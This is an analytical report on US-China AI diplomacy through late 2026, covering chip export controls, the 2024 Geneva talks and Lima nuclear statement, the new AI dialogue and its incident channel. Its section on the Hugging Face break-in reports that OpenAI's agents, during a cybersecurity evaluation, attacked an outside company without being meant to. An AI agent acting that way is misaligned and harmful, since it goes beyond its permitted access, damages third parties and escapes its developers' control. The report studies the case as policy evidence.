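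Anthropic argued for tighter controls in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, a policy memo published on 14 May. The company said that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, companies in both countries would release products faster and spend less time making them safe, and both governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It argued that a secure lead would give American companies time to be careful. Anthropic warned that Chinese developers could narrow the gap to a few months by using loopholes in the controls, computing power abroad and large-scale distillation.

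The memo describes a real danger, but American companies hurry partly because they compete with each other, not only because of Chinese competition. A lead over China doesn't guarantee caution either. American companies were already ahead when the Trump administration was denouncing regulation, and the administration changed its mind only because of an American model, Mythos. Anthropic would also gain commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which doesn't make its argument wrong but is a reason to examine it closely.

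Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, criticised the memo for not explaining how the deeper safety talks Anthropic wanted with China could survive what he called the "sharper competitive denial" it also wanted. He argued that if Americans publicly treat Chinese progress in AI as the product of theft, loopholes and authoritarian ambition, technical experts on the two sides will find it harder to talk. Fudan's researchers gave some support to this from the Chinese side, calling chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both governments' sincerity in the AI dialogue.

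Triolo's critics can point out that the dialogue went ahead despite substantial US restrictions. Beijing confirmed it five days after Anthropic published its memo, while the Blackwell ban was in force and the White House was accusing Chinese companies of copying on an industrial scale. In September the two governments agreed on the incident channel without a deal on chips. But an incident channel requires little technical trust, and Triolo was concerned with deeper work, such as specialists comparing how they test models. Tough controls could damage that work even if officials kept meeting.

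Sebastian Mallaby, the journalist who suggested trading looser controls for a safety pact, called the controls "an act of aggression". He argued that they had not prevented China from building powerful AI, so Washington would lose little by giving some of them up.

If the controls have done so little to hold China back, however, Beijing has little reason to make concessions to have them removed. Mallaby could reply that the controls slow China down and raise its costs without stopping it, so easing them would be worth something to Beijing and would hurt Washington less than it fears. That is plausible, but the H200 is a discouraging precedent. Washington offered hundreds of thousands of the chips, and Beijing declined most of them even though no one had yet asked it for a safety promise.

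Another objection to Mallaby's bargain is that the chips would arrive within months, while a safety commitment has to hold for years and is hard to verify. China could take delivery and then ignore its promise. Washington could reduce that risk by issuing licences in stages and suspending them if Beijing did not keep its side. The January rule already attaches conditions to each licence, so officials would have a legal model to build on. However, the testing and payment conditions on the H200 had already annoyed Beijing, which would probably object more strongly to a condition on how Chinese companies develop AI.

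None of the four positions has been properly tested. Trump eased the H200 controls for money, so he did not try Mallaby's idea of trading chips for safety. He did not follow McGuire and Anthropic either, since he loosened controls on one chip before his government tightened others. The sceptics were probably right that a large bargain over chips was unlikely, partly because Beijing had little interest in the H200 and Washington refused to sell anything better.

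### The November 2026 restrictions

On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from advanced chips they may not buy. Sellers need a licence if they know that their advanced chips are for a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. That group has more than 20 members, including China. Officials review licence applications case by case.

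"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres that work together as one system. An H200 has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 chips. A small business in China could still rent some computing power abroad, but a company training a large model would soon reach the limit. The 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in the summer would be about 13 times the limit.

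The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. A data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after buying its chips needs a licence. Those that were doing so before the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because it did not consider them the same security threat.

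Most advanced chips exported to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, whoever the customer is, because the Commerce Department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their standing in the export control system. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that Washington had never enforced.

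*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department put the rule into effect without first asking for comments, a procedure that agencies often reserve for emergencies. The rule followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned as head of Nvidia the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former chief.

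Bessent had publicly accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it." Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and ordered its release. So the Treasury, which led the AI dialogue for Washington, was also responsible for the year's toughest new chip restriction. Bessent evidently did not think the talks required him to hold back on chips, a position close to McGuire's advice.

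The rule interfered with an arrangement Beijing had encouraged, in which ByteDance and Tencent used American chips abroad and left the mainland market to Chinese chipmakers. The H200s they buy already need American licences, so the new rule mainly threatens the computing power that they and others rent. If Chinese companies lose access to it, Beijing may have to let more American chips into the country or ask its developers to rely on Chinese ones sooner than they would like.

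China responded on 17 November, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning Washington was applying its law to business between other countries. He said they went against the two sides' common understandings and that China would take the necessary steps to protect its interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

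The Commerce Ministry was more explicit, threatening countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", but it also called for a return to consultation and cooperation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). It did not specify the countermeasures (EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026)). In June it had only urged Washington to correct its practices. The stronger language fits Trivium's view that Beijing would tolerate the existing controls but not a sudden escalation, though a government that wanted all the controls gone would also have protested.

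Neither ministry's published answer mentioned the AI dialogue. The rule had come out the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi for the third time that year. Beijing went ahead with the meeting.

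## Whether different priorities prevented agreement in the Geneva talks of 2024

The sceptics' fourth premise is that talks will yield nothing of substance unless the two governments trade concessions. Before 2026, only one case could test this. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for their governments' first official talks on AI, and agreed on very little. Six months later, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both declared that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Washington had not eased its chip controls in the meantime, and Beijing was still protesting against them.

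### What each side wanted in Geneva

At their November 2023 summit in Woodside, near San Francisco, Biden and Xi had agreed on talks between experts. The Americans had hoped to go further and bar AI from the systems that control both countries' nuclear weapons. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* judged that goal too ambitious, partly because the two governments had hardly discussed military AI before. The presidents set up no formal talks on the nuclear question, but Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was to keep discussing it with Wang Yi, China's top foreign policy official.

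Just before the Geneva meeting, a US official told reporters that the talks would not promote joint research and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* quoted an official who expected an exchange of views on technical risks and no "particular deliverables". So the US had ruled out any trade involving chips before the talks began. It was also not trying to reach an agreement, which makes Geneva a weak test of whether different priorities prevented one.

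The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel. Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology at the White House National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the Americans. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

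Both delegations stressed that they wanted to prevent a computer from starting a nuclear war. Each government also used its readout to complain about the other. The Americans raised "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC", according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) noted that Watson did not say what misuse she meant. Geopolitechs thought she probably meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights abuses.

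Yang's department published the Chinese readout on WeChat. In the translation by Geopolitechs, China took "a stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure" over AI. It also wanted the United Nations to play the leading role in governing AI. The Americans spoke of building "global consensus" and did not mention the UN.

China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese tried to reverse the tightening of US technology controls and proposed joint research and development projects. These are the requests that the sceptics' second premise describes, and Washington had refused both in advance.

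The Economist reported that Chinese representatives refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip restrictions. That is harder to reconcile with the two governments' readouts, which both describe an exchange of views on AI's risks and how to manage them. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which falls short of refusing to discuss safety.

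### Why there was no second round

The two governments issued no joint statement after Geneva, but in August 2024 Sullivan and Wang Yi agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). That round did not take place before Biden left office. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to pick up the dialogue, but they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

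China's priorities therefore do not explain why the channel lapsed after January 2025. They may explain the delay in the preceding months, but the American election may also explain it, because Beijing had reason to wait until it knew who would be president.

### The nuclear statement in Lima

When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The Chinese readout has almost the same sentence, as Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* shows. Only the American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

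The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, so either country could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise a commander. The Los Angeles Times describes it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, a much broader promise than either government published. Neither readout mentions a way to check compliance.

Discussing the statement in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. He was more worried that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on "basically anything" in either field, and said, "you need to start somewhere".

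Neither president changed his position on chips. Xi attacked the American policy of "small yard, high fences", meaning strict controls on a limited set of technologies. Biden defended the policy, and Sullivan said it would continue until the end of Biden's term.

A sceptic could reasonably argue that the Lima statement was too easy to count as a substantive agreement, because Washington had already made the same commitment on its own. A year earlier, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, had told Breaking Defense that any agreement with China would be "low-hanging fruit", and that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons.

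China had been more reluctant to commit. The State Department had been pressing Beijing and Moscow to match the American commitment on AI and nuclear weapons, and Beijing had declined to sign an American declaration on military AI that more than 50 other governments supported. In Lima, a reporter reminded Sullivan that China had also stayed out of a recent agreement in Seoul on AI and nuclear launches. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement before Lima. When reporters asked whether China's position had changed, Sullivan replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

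The Americans thus got something they had wanted for at least a year, without making concessions on chips. This is evidence against premise 4 if "nothing of substance" means nothing that either government cares about, but it is consistent with the weaker premise that neither side will limit anything it wants to do unless it gets a concession in return.

It is also unclear how much the Geneva talks contributed to the Lima statement. AI Safety in China credits them with producing it, and a week after Geneva, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) suggested human control of nuclear weapons as a subject for later talks. But Sullivan and Wang Yi had been handling the nuclear question since Woodside, and they met for two days in Beijing that August. RSIS described the officials in Geneva as mid-level, so if the statement came mainly from Sullivan and Wang's conversations, their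 seniority may have mattered as much to its success as the subject did.

### Competing explanations

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, blames the failure in Geneva on a mismatch between the two sides. Much like McGuire, he describes American technical experts facing Chinese foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. He concludes that the two sides "expected to have different conversations about AI".

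The lists of participants only partly support Singer's account. A diplomat led the Chinese delegation, but most of the other agencies represented in it deal with science, industry, the economy or the internet. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) disputes what Singer says about the American side, arguing that generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council ran the channel and that the meeting sorely lacked technical expertise. The governments named the agencies but not most of the individuals, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

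In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former US official who now works there, called the Biden-era talks "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared". He wants officials to agree on an agenda and on what they expect to achieve before they meet. Better preparation would probably have helped, but it could not have removed the disagreement entirely. The Americans had publicly ruled out negotiating over export controls, and the Chinese raised them anyway.

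Geopolitechs suggests that Beijing treated the AI talks, like earlier climate talks, as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations with the United States, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. If so, Chinese officials would naturally have thought that a major dispute over AI chips belonged in a meeting about AI. Different priorities mattered in Geneva, mainly because they left the two sides without a common agenda.

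Sullivan emphasises Chinese suspicion. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". He also thinks they felt less urgency and found American worries about loss of control "a bit abstract", because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy while American companies were racing to build AI that could match humans at any intellectual task.

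Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that the Chinese were as indifferent to extreme risks as they seemed. He points out that Chinese developers follow American research closely and complain that they lack the computing power to keep up. If he is right, some of the officials who dismissed those risks as theoretical may have been bargaining.

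Sullivan's explanation does not easily account for Lima, where Xi accepted the nuclear statement, an American proposal to limit a capability. The most likely reason is that it restricted both countries equally and did not preserve an American lead. A limit on frontier models in 2024 would have held China back while it was still behind. Some Americans suspect instead that agreements with China favor China. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington believes in hindsight that China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama-era cybersecurity negotiations disadvantaged American companies.

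In a July 2026 Brookings article, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander give a simpler explanation of the announcement the two presidents made in Lima. In their account, each government thought it wise to keep humans in charge of its nuclear weapons, whatever the other did, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The article suggests that any understandings from the AI dialogue might be reached in the same way.

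Their account explains why neither side had to concede anything to make the statement, but it explains less well why China took a year to make it. Beijing may have preferred to help write a statement in a meeting of two equal powers rather than sign an American declaration. That would fit what Chinese officials said about equal standing in 2026, but Sullivan would not speak for the Chinese, and the Chinese readout gives no reason.

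### Three kinds of agreement

The sceptics' premise looks plausible largely because people use the word "agreement" for quite different things.

Different priorities can help two governments reach an agreement, because each can give up something it values less to get something it values more. Trading access to advanced chips for safety commitments would be one example. Such a trade fails if one side refuses to give up what the other wants, as Washington did with advanced chips in 2024. It also requires a way to check that both sides comply.

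Parallel statements, such as the one in Lima, require much less of the two governments. Each announces something it already prefers, so they need to agree on only one point, regardless of how important each thinks it is. Each also has less reason to cheat, because it is not acting against its own wishes. But preferences can change, and China-US Focus warned in June 2024 that such statements would be hard to verify and enforce.

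The main weakness of parallel statements is that they can't make a government do what it doesn't want to do. Washington and Beijing could both declare that AI must not help terrorists make biological weapons. But a statement of existing preferences would not stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of powerful models while Beijing wants them published.

MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that the regular work of the dialogue be an exchange of technical practice, in which specialists show each other how they test and secure AI models and each government decides for itself what to do with the information. They would begin with a short list of risks, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and unreliable models in critical infrastructure. They would keep export controls, China's policy on open models and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They use the word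 "parallel", borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, for an arrangement in which neither side adopts a safety measure merely because the other does.

Singer also wants to start with testing. The two sides could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the problem. Singer would not let them reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or share specialised knowledge in fields such as biology. He wants the US government to work closely with American AI companies so that officials do not accidentally give away trade secrets, but also to remember that the companies have their own interests.

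Different priorities can hinder this kind of exchange, as they did in Geneva, because officials who think a risk is theoretical have little reason to compare ways of measuring it. Even willing participants work slowly. By February 2023, in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, the Chinese experts had proposed 64 AI terms, the Americans had proposed 42, and the two sides had a joint interpretation of 25, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security*. At a meeting a year later, they discussed the first six, including "autonomy" and "lethality".

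| | What it requires | Whether different priorities block it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade of concessions | Each side values what it gets above what it gives, and can check that the other complies | Only if one side refuses to give what the other wants most | Chips for safety, which Washington ruled out in 2024 |
| Parallel statements | One point on which both already agree | No, but they limit the choice of subjects | The Lima nuclear statement |
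| Exchange of technical practice | Suitable specialists, shared terms and a risk that both take seriously | Yes, if one side thinks the risk is only theoretical | The Brookings-Tsinghua work on terms, outside government |

Premise 4 is therefore true almost by definition if only a trade of concessions counts as substance. A forecaster who also counts parallel statements or technical exchanges needs another reason to expect failure.

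### Whether 2026 was different

The day before Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Singer wrote that 2026 was a much better time to talk than 2024. He agreed with the sceptics that Washington should refuse to trade chips for safety, and he thought a grand bargain over AI was neither realistic nor desirable. But he thought China now took extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab had developed its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's. Singer also expected Chinese models to match the hacking abilities of Mythos and GPT-5.5 soon, and Beijing would then face the same dangers from its own companies' products.

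Sullivan also saw this change, saying that China's leaders had more at stake than in 2024 and felt more urgency. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked the two governments to revive their official talks. The next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, used the Munich Security Conference to call for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China.

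A sceptic can answer that none of these people was negotiating for Beijing. Researchers in Shanghai may measure extreme risks carefully, but McGuire believes the leadership still cares more about catching up. He also draws a different conclusion from China's progress, warning that Chinese AI-enabled cyberattacks and military operations may soon be the biggest national security threat to the United States and its allies. On that view, more capable models make China more dangerous as well as more exposed, and Americans should hesitate to help Chinese specialists improve their testing.

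McGuire's argument applies mainly to how much the Americans should share. It gives little reason to avoid parallel statements, which reveal nothing technical. In May Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that Trump and Xi reaffirm the Lima commitment and perhaps go further, for instance by planning how to communicate in an emergency caused by AI. Trump, Bessent and Guo announced no such reaffirmation when they described the AI talks that month, although repeating an existing sentence would have required no concession from either country.

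American politics was another obstacle. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May that there was "almost no support" among US policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

The Asia Society report describes a problem that would remain even if both governments had the same priorities. In each country, the people who know how to test frontier models can't make policy, and that knowledge is missing from the agencies with power. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), relies on voluntary arrangements with AI companies and can't stop a release. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new director four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication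 of its test results. China also has no agency with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. The report estimates that the two countries will need at least one to two years to build a working arrangement.

As a partial remedy, MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each government send senior officials and technical experts together. They had heard rumours that Beijing might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body. Cai would have far more authority than Yang Tao had in Geneva, but they feared that without specialists the first meeting would again turn to politics.

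## What the talks had produced by December 2026

By early December 2026, American and Chinese officials had met at least once to talk about AI, and their governments had agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Bessent also announced that the two presidents had agreed on a rule about military AI, but Beijing's published account of their meeting does not include it. Whether these results disprove the forecast that the talks would produce nothing of substance depends on what counts as substance.

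### Five steps from a meeting to a commitment

In ascending order of how much they ask of a government, talks can produce:

1. A meeting. Officials who speak for their governments discuss AI.
2. A standing channel. The two sides have a schedule of talks or a line that stays open, so contact no longer depends on the next summit.
3. A shared statement. Both governments publish the same position on a question about AI itself, as they did in Lima in 2024.
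4. A commitment that changes conduct. A government promises to do something it would not otherwise do, or to give up something it would.
5. A commitment that the other side can check.

The order of the steps is only rough, because governments can reach the third without the second, as Biden and Xi did when they made their Lima statement after the Geneva talks had stalled. A result should count only if both governments confirm it, since one side's description of what the other accepted may be mistaken or self-serving. An agreement to set something up should count for less than actually setting it up.

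Esposito's forecast of no binding commitments applied to the fourth and fifth steps. A much lower step would have satisfied Ding, who asked only for a signal that cooperation could continue.

### From the July plans to the first session

Bessent had expected the first consultation by 14 July, but it had not taken place by then. Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times. Asia Times expected frontier-model risks and intellectual property protection to top the agenda of Xi's visit to Washington in September. Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted to talk because they feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in AI. Bessent had said the opposite in May, that Washington could talk because it was ahead. Neither explanation is good evidence of why the talks happened, because each flatters the side that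 gave it.

On 4 September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Laurie Chen, 2026) cited two sources who expected the Treasury Secretary to lead a session in the middle of the month. It would be the first official US-China meeting devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office.

Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Almost 18 weeks earlier, Bessent had predicted a wait of four to eight weeks. The delay is weak evidence for the sceptics' argument, because Beijing spent part of the summer deciding which officials to send, and the state visit gave both bureaucracies a deadline. Disagreement over the agenda may also have contributed to the delay.

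The New York meeting may have amounted to less than Chen's sources had described. Bessent and He also lead their countries' trade negotiations, and they were preparing a summit that would deal with tariffs, coal and fentanyl, so they probably spent only part of the meeting on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel. Melanie Hart, the former State Department official, had said she would judge the talks by whether China sent technical experts. The officials whom reporters named were trade negotiators, so it is unclear whether China sent any experts.

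### The September texts compared

After the Washington summit, both governments published results that included passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House released its list, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September, the summit's last day, and China's State Council published its own on Saturday. Earlier on the 25th, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) had reported that the presidents finished without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the two leaders met.

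| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
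| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two passages match almost sentence for sentence, so officials must have negotiated the wording. In May, Bessent and Guo had described different purposes for the dialogue, but now both governments had put the same purpose in writing.

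Both governments referred to the "next" exchange, which implies that they already counted one, presumably the New York meeting. The American statement used "by" where the Chinese one used "in", a small difference, but a session in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) says "the next round to be held in November", which sounds more like a separate session of officials than a conversation between presidents.

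The difference in names is more revealing. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. A day later, the State Council used "AI" throughout its own text. The choice of word has no practical effect, but the mismatch is a reason for caution about other agreements that only American officials have described.

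The AI passages are also short. Neither mentions non-state actors, model testing, open-weight models, guardrails, chips or joint development. Both omit intellectual property, which Asia Times had expected near the top of the agenda.

### How the incident channel would work

The single clause in each text is all the two governments have jointly published about the channel. Berkowitz noted that commentators compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. That hotline, a teleprinter link set up in 1963, needed no definition of a crisis because the leaders themselves decided when to use it. But if officials are to send warnings routinely, they have to know which events to report without asking a president each time.

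*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz could not establish what notice each side would give the other. The nearest thing to a definition is the American proposal in New York, which covered incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Each government would find it hard to judge whether an incident met that test for the other. If an agent built by an American company broke into the network of a Chinese port, American officials would have to guess whether Beijing would regard the intrusion as a threat to its security, and they might know less about the port than about the agent.

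Bessent added in November that each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models, but he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Seven weeks after the summit, the two governments were still developing the alert channel.

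Neither government has named the office that will run the AI channel. The US State Department has exchanged arms control notices with Moscow since 1988 through a centre staffed day and night. An AI channel would need the same hours of staffing and people who can tell a serious malfunction from a trivial one. The Treasury, which led the talks, does not test AI models. CAISI does, but it has little authority, as the Asia Society report had already described.

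For a warning to do any good, a company would first have to notice that something had gone wrong and tell its own government. American officials would then have to decide whether to inform Beijing and how much to reveal. Chinese officials would have to believe the warning and reach the threatened network's operator in time for them to act.

The first link, from developers to their government, may be the weakest on the American side. Trump's June executive order relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, and members of Congress had only proposed federal reports on serious incidents. Chinese officials have more control over their companies, but a Chinese company that has lost control of a model may not want to tell them.

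Sending a warning also has drawbacks, because the government admits a failure and may show the other side what a model can do. But silence could be worse if the victim discovers the intrusion and takes it for a deliberate attack. Tsinghua's Xiao Qian had raised this danger in May, and it is the best argument for the channel. A government could abuse the channel by passing off a real attack as an accident, so the recipient would have to investigate each message. Even a doubtful explanation still gives officials a reason to wait before they retaliate.

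Two groups of researchers have proposed rules. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel limited to technical information about incidents. Officials would use it regularly outside emergencies so that it works in one. It would cover shared risks, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties, and unintended effects across borders. Officials would use other means to deal with attacks they clearly attribute to a state. This would keep the hardest disputes out of the channel, but many incidents are ambiguous at first, and a quick explanation matters most for those.

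In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose adding regular meetings modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea and in the air. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see value in them. The September agreement probably meets the last condition, but it does less well on the first two because it sets only one date and its scope, "risks and benefits", could cover almost anything.

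Political disputes have also interrupted the maritime talks that served as their model. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. China has more than once cut off or refused military contacts to show its displeasure, when the other side most wanted to talk.

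At the September summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report. The governments have not explained how the military line and the AI channel would fit together. An AI-driven intrusion into a military network could plausibly fall under either, and officials would lose time if they had to argue during the incident about which one to use.

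### Whether the Hugging Face break-in would have required a warning

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The two governments agreed on the incident channel two months later, so neither could have used it at the time. The case still shows why the missing definition matters.

The September texts would not have required Washington to warn Beijing about it. The governments agreed to establish a channel, but neither published a promise to send anything through it. Logogram's researchers want participation to be voluntary, so they would not have required a warning either.

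Whether the channel should cover such an event depends on how its scope is defined. OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack an outside company, so the case fits "malfunctions" and "loss of control" on Logogram's list. It is less clear whether the case fits the American proposal. Hugging Face is an American company, and the FBI or a court in California could deal with damage there without Beijing's help. Officials could reasonably have treated the affair as a domestic crime or accident.

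But Hugging Face also hosts the open-weight models of Chinese developers, and people worldwide download from it. An intruder who altered those files could harm users in China within hours. The agents might also have attacked other networks, including Chinese ones, before anyone stopped them. A sensible rule would therefore require a warning as soon as an incident could spread to the other country. Such a rule would produce more false alarms, and American companies would probably object to telling Beijing about failures that never reached China.

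If a Chinese company's agents had attacked the same website, Washington would have wanted to know that it was an accident. A broad definition is easier to defend because either country could be the victim next time.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times quoted him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", whereas in May he had talked of spreading American values. He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology".

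Comparing how each country tests its models would be a real addition to the dialogue, but in November it was only something Bessent expected. Such exchanges are difficult even between companies in the same country. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models.

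Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department announced new restrictions on Chinese access to American chips. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to establish such guardrails for AI safety. It also reported Trump's remark that both leaders were strongly interested in superintelligence, though they did not discuss a definition. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of an agreement because it specifies no limit and appears in neither the Chinese readout nor the remarks by Bessent that Reuters reported the next day.

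Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He counted this among the trip's major achievements and said competition between the two countries would not affect it.

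Bessent gave two versions of the rule in one interview. The first covers "any" military decision that an AI system makes. The second covers only major operations: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A swarm of drones that chose its own targets in a small clash would break the first version but might not break the second. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe an officer who approves each strike or a general who approves a campaign and leaves the strikes to software. More than a week after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

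The Chinese readout does not confirm Bessent's account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He does not mention military decisions, and the readout presents the sentence as Xi's view, not as something the two leaders agreed on. Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report has the same sentence and also omits military AI.

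Xinhua published both versions the day before Bessent's interview, so their omission of the rule he described was not a denial. Xi's general principle is compatible with that rule, and Beijing may have accepted the rule during the talks and seen no need to publish it. But both governments published the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, while the Shenzhen rule, which would cover far more weapons, rests only on Bessent's word. The September episode over the name "super intelligence" shows why relying on one minister's account matters.

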